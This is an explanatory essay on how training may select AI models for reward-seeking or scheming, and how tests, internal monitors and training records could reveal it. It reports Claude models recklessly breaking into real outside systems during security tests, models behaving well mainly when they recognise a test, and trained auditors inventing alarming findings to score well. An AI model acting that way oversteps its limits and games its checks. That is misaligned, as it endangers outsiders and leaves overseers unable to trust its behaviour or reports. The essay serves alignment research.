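*Physics of RL*, a forum post, hypothesizes that training on a wider variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A model trained on many kinds of task may learn a general habit of working out what the grader checks, rather than a special trick for each kind. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts in training, divided evenly among the kinds of task. Each trick takes 20 attempts at its own kind of task to learn, while the habit takes 400 attempts at tasks of any kind. With ten kinds of task, the model can learn every trick in its first 200 attempts, before the habit has formed. With 500 kinds, it makes only two attempts at each, too few to learn any of the tricks, but its 1,000 attempts are more than enough to learn the habit.

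*Physics of RL* works out a more detailed version. In its model, an attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and both approaches can eventually earn a perfect score. Variety favours reward-seeking if reasoning about reward brings some advantage on average and the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as the special tricks do. Even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety can make up for that. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor.

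The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help at all when the model does think about reward. A reader also objected that arithmetic generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking. This objection limits the argument. Variety favours general habits over narrow ones, but "work out what this person wants and do it" is also a general habit. Which habit gets selected depends on how often the grader rewards something the person didn't want.

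Measurements could help test such arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Recklessness without concealment

Alarming behaviour is not always evidence of a hidden goal. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four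 cases.

That finding is evidence against deliberate deception, but its strength depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice concealment. It doesn't establish what goals the models had. A model that wanted a high score would have continued, as would one that gave too much weight to finishing any task, or one that cared about outsiders but accepted the simulation story too easily.

Further tests could distinguish these explanations. If a model stops once it has overwhelming evidence that the target is real, its mistake was mainly about the facts. If it continues, developers could change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did. A model that stopped only when it believed the grader rewarded restraint would look like a reward-seeker.

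### Evidence that training hasn't used up

A test remains useful if training hasn't raised the chance that a model with the wrong goal will pass it. But a new situation helps only if the rival goals would lead to different actions there. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Testing it on hundreds of new levels with the coin in the same place would not have shown whether its goal was to reach the coin or to run right, though a single level with the coin elsewhere might have. *From personas to intentions* similarly criticises current methods for describing a model's character, most of which record typical behaviour instead of looking for evidence that separates competing motives.

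Changing a model's beliefs allows the task to stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the belief. But the method may eventually stop working. In a discussion of the Højmark study, a reader asked whether it works partly because nobody has yet used it in training. If developers began to reward models for behaving the same under either belief, some models might learn to distrust the documents while still following the grader.

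Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal a motive that it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues report two findings from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, including in episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently according to how easy they were to exploit, and suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The second finding is stronger because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour. Even so, a model can be aware of its grader without wanting to please it.

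Training on such a measurement would spoil it, just as penalizing visible faults does. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use a monitor without penalizing what it finds. When the monitor detects cheating, training may change only a designated set of the network's settings, which developers later delete. This removed some kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, though Hu and colleagues tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

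The training record is useful because later training can't alter it. But developers need more of it than the scoring rule, because Soubki and colleagues found that the same rule can make a trait more or less common, depending on whether the trait correlates with good answers. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* finds that the strategies a model happens to try early can determine what it ends up learning, because early successes lead to more attempts of the same kind.

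A useful record includes samples of what the model tried, with the score for each. For the model that checks expense claims, this record could show whether errors on small claims stayed the same while errors on large ones disappeared. That pattern would suggest selected concealment. It would also help to know whether the model's first errors were accidents and whether it began writing about the auditors before or after the visible errors stopped.

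### Models that recognize a test

Inferring a model's goals from its behaviour is harder if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose a model with the intended goal always passes, while a model with a rival goal behaves well 98% of the time when it recognizes a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the rival model recognizes half of all tests, it will pass 64% of them, and a pass raises the developer's confidence that the model has the intended goal from 50% to 61%. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, it will pass 91% of them, and a pass raises her confidence to only 52%. This can happen even if training never selected on these tests, because the model itself changes its behaviour when it recognizes one.

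Højmark and colleagues give examples from tests that openly stated the conflict between grader and users. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. It was following the grader, but the test would have counted it as loyal to users. Another model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. The newer GPT-5.5 also interpreted the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

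Recognizing a test isn't itself a sign of bad aims, since a student who notices the examiner may go on working exactly as before. Recognition also doesn't always improve behaviour. The Claude models that broke into outside systems had been told they were in a simulation, and accepting this seems to have made them less careful.

Developers also use AI models to run tests, and those models are products of selection too. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that automated auditors often stage unrealistic situations and that current systems largely fail against models trained to resist them. When Rosu and Wang trained their own auditor, it exploited the first two scoring methods they tried. It learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established.

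An auditor's report is therefore selected behaviour, so a developer has to ask how likely the auditor would be to write the same report after finding nothing. Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with no planted fault, which kept false alarms low.

### Whether the intended goal wins anyway

A well-behaved model may well have the intended goal, because selection favours that goal too wherever the grader is accurate. For example, a model whose goal is to write correct programs passes every correct test. There are also reasons to expect the intended goal before selection begins. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that developers' written principles and the human writing in a model's early training may make the intended motivations especially salient. They also think many current models finish training without trying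 some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, and training can't reinforce something a model has never tried.

If these reasons justify odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the intended goal, the developer will be about 90% confident after the model passes her test, even if a model with the rival goal would pass 95% of the time. Her confidence is reasonable, but almost all of it comes from these reasons rather than the test. Someone who starts from even odds will be only about 51% confident after the same result, and more tests of the same kind will do very little to settle their disagreement.

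Flaws in the grader can also let a rival goal overtake an intended goal that starts with an advantage. In the earlier example, 3 of the 100 tests contain mistakes, and the rival goal scores 100 against the intended goal's 97. If every goal gains or loses influence in proportion to its score in each round of training, the rival gains about 3% on the intended goal each round. After 100 rounds, it has gained by a factor of 21, which turns odds of 9 to 1 for the intended goal into roughly 7 to 3 against it. Real training might stop well before this point. The intended goal could also survive alongside a small separate habit of giving the answers that mistaken tests accept, which would remove most of the rival's advantage.

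Some people expect training to favour simple goals, because a network needs fewer parameters to represent them. Following instructions is a fairly simple goal, which supports the hopeful view, but so is getting a high score. Mallen and Shlegeris think that simplicity may favour fitness-seeking and scheming, because one general motive can guide behaviour everywhere. A preference for speed might favour narrow habits over both, since habits need less reasoning. On the other hand, many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes scheming more likely if each goal has a similar chance of arising. Nobody has shown how to weigh these considerations, so they can't justify much confidence in any particular goal.

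Developers can do more about the grader, either by correcting the mistaken tests or by changing the training instructions so that following them earns the full reward. If the instructions say the aim of an exercise is to pass every test, including the mistaken ones, a model whose goal is to follow instructions also scores 100. This technique, *inoculation prompting*, removes the rival's advantage in that exercise, but Højmark and colleagues caution that it can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.
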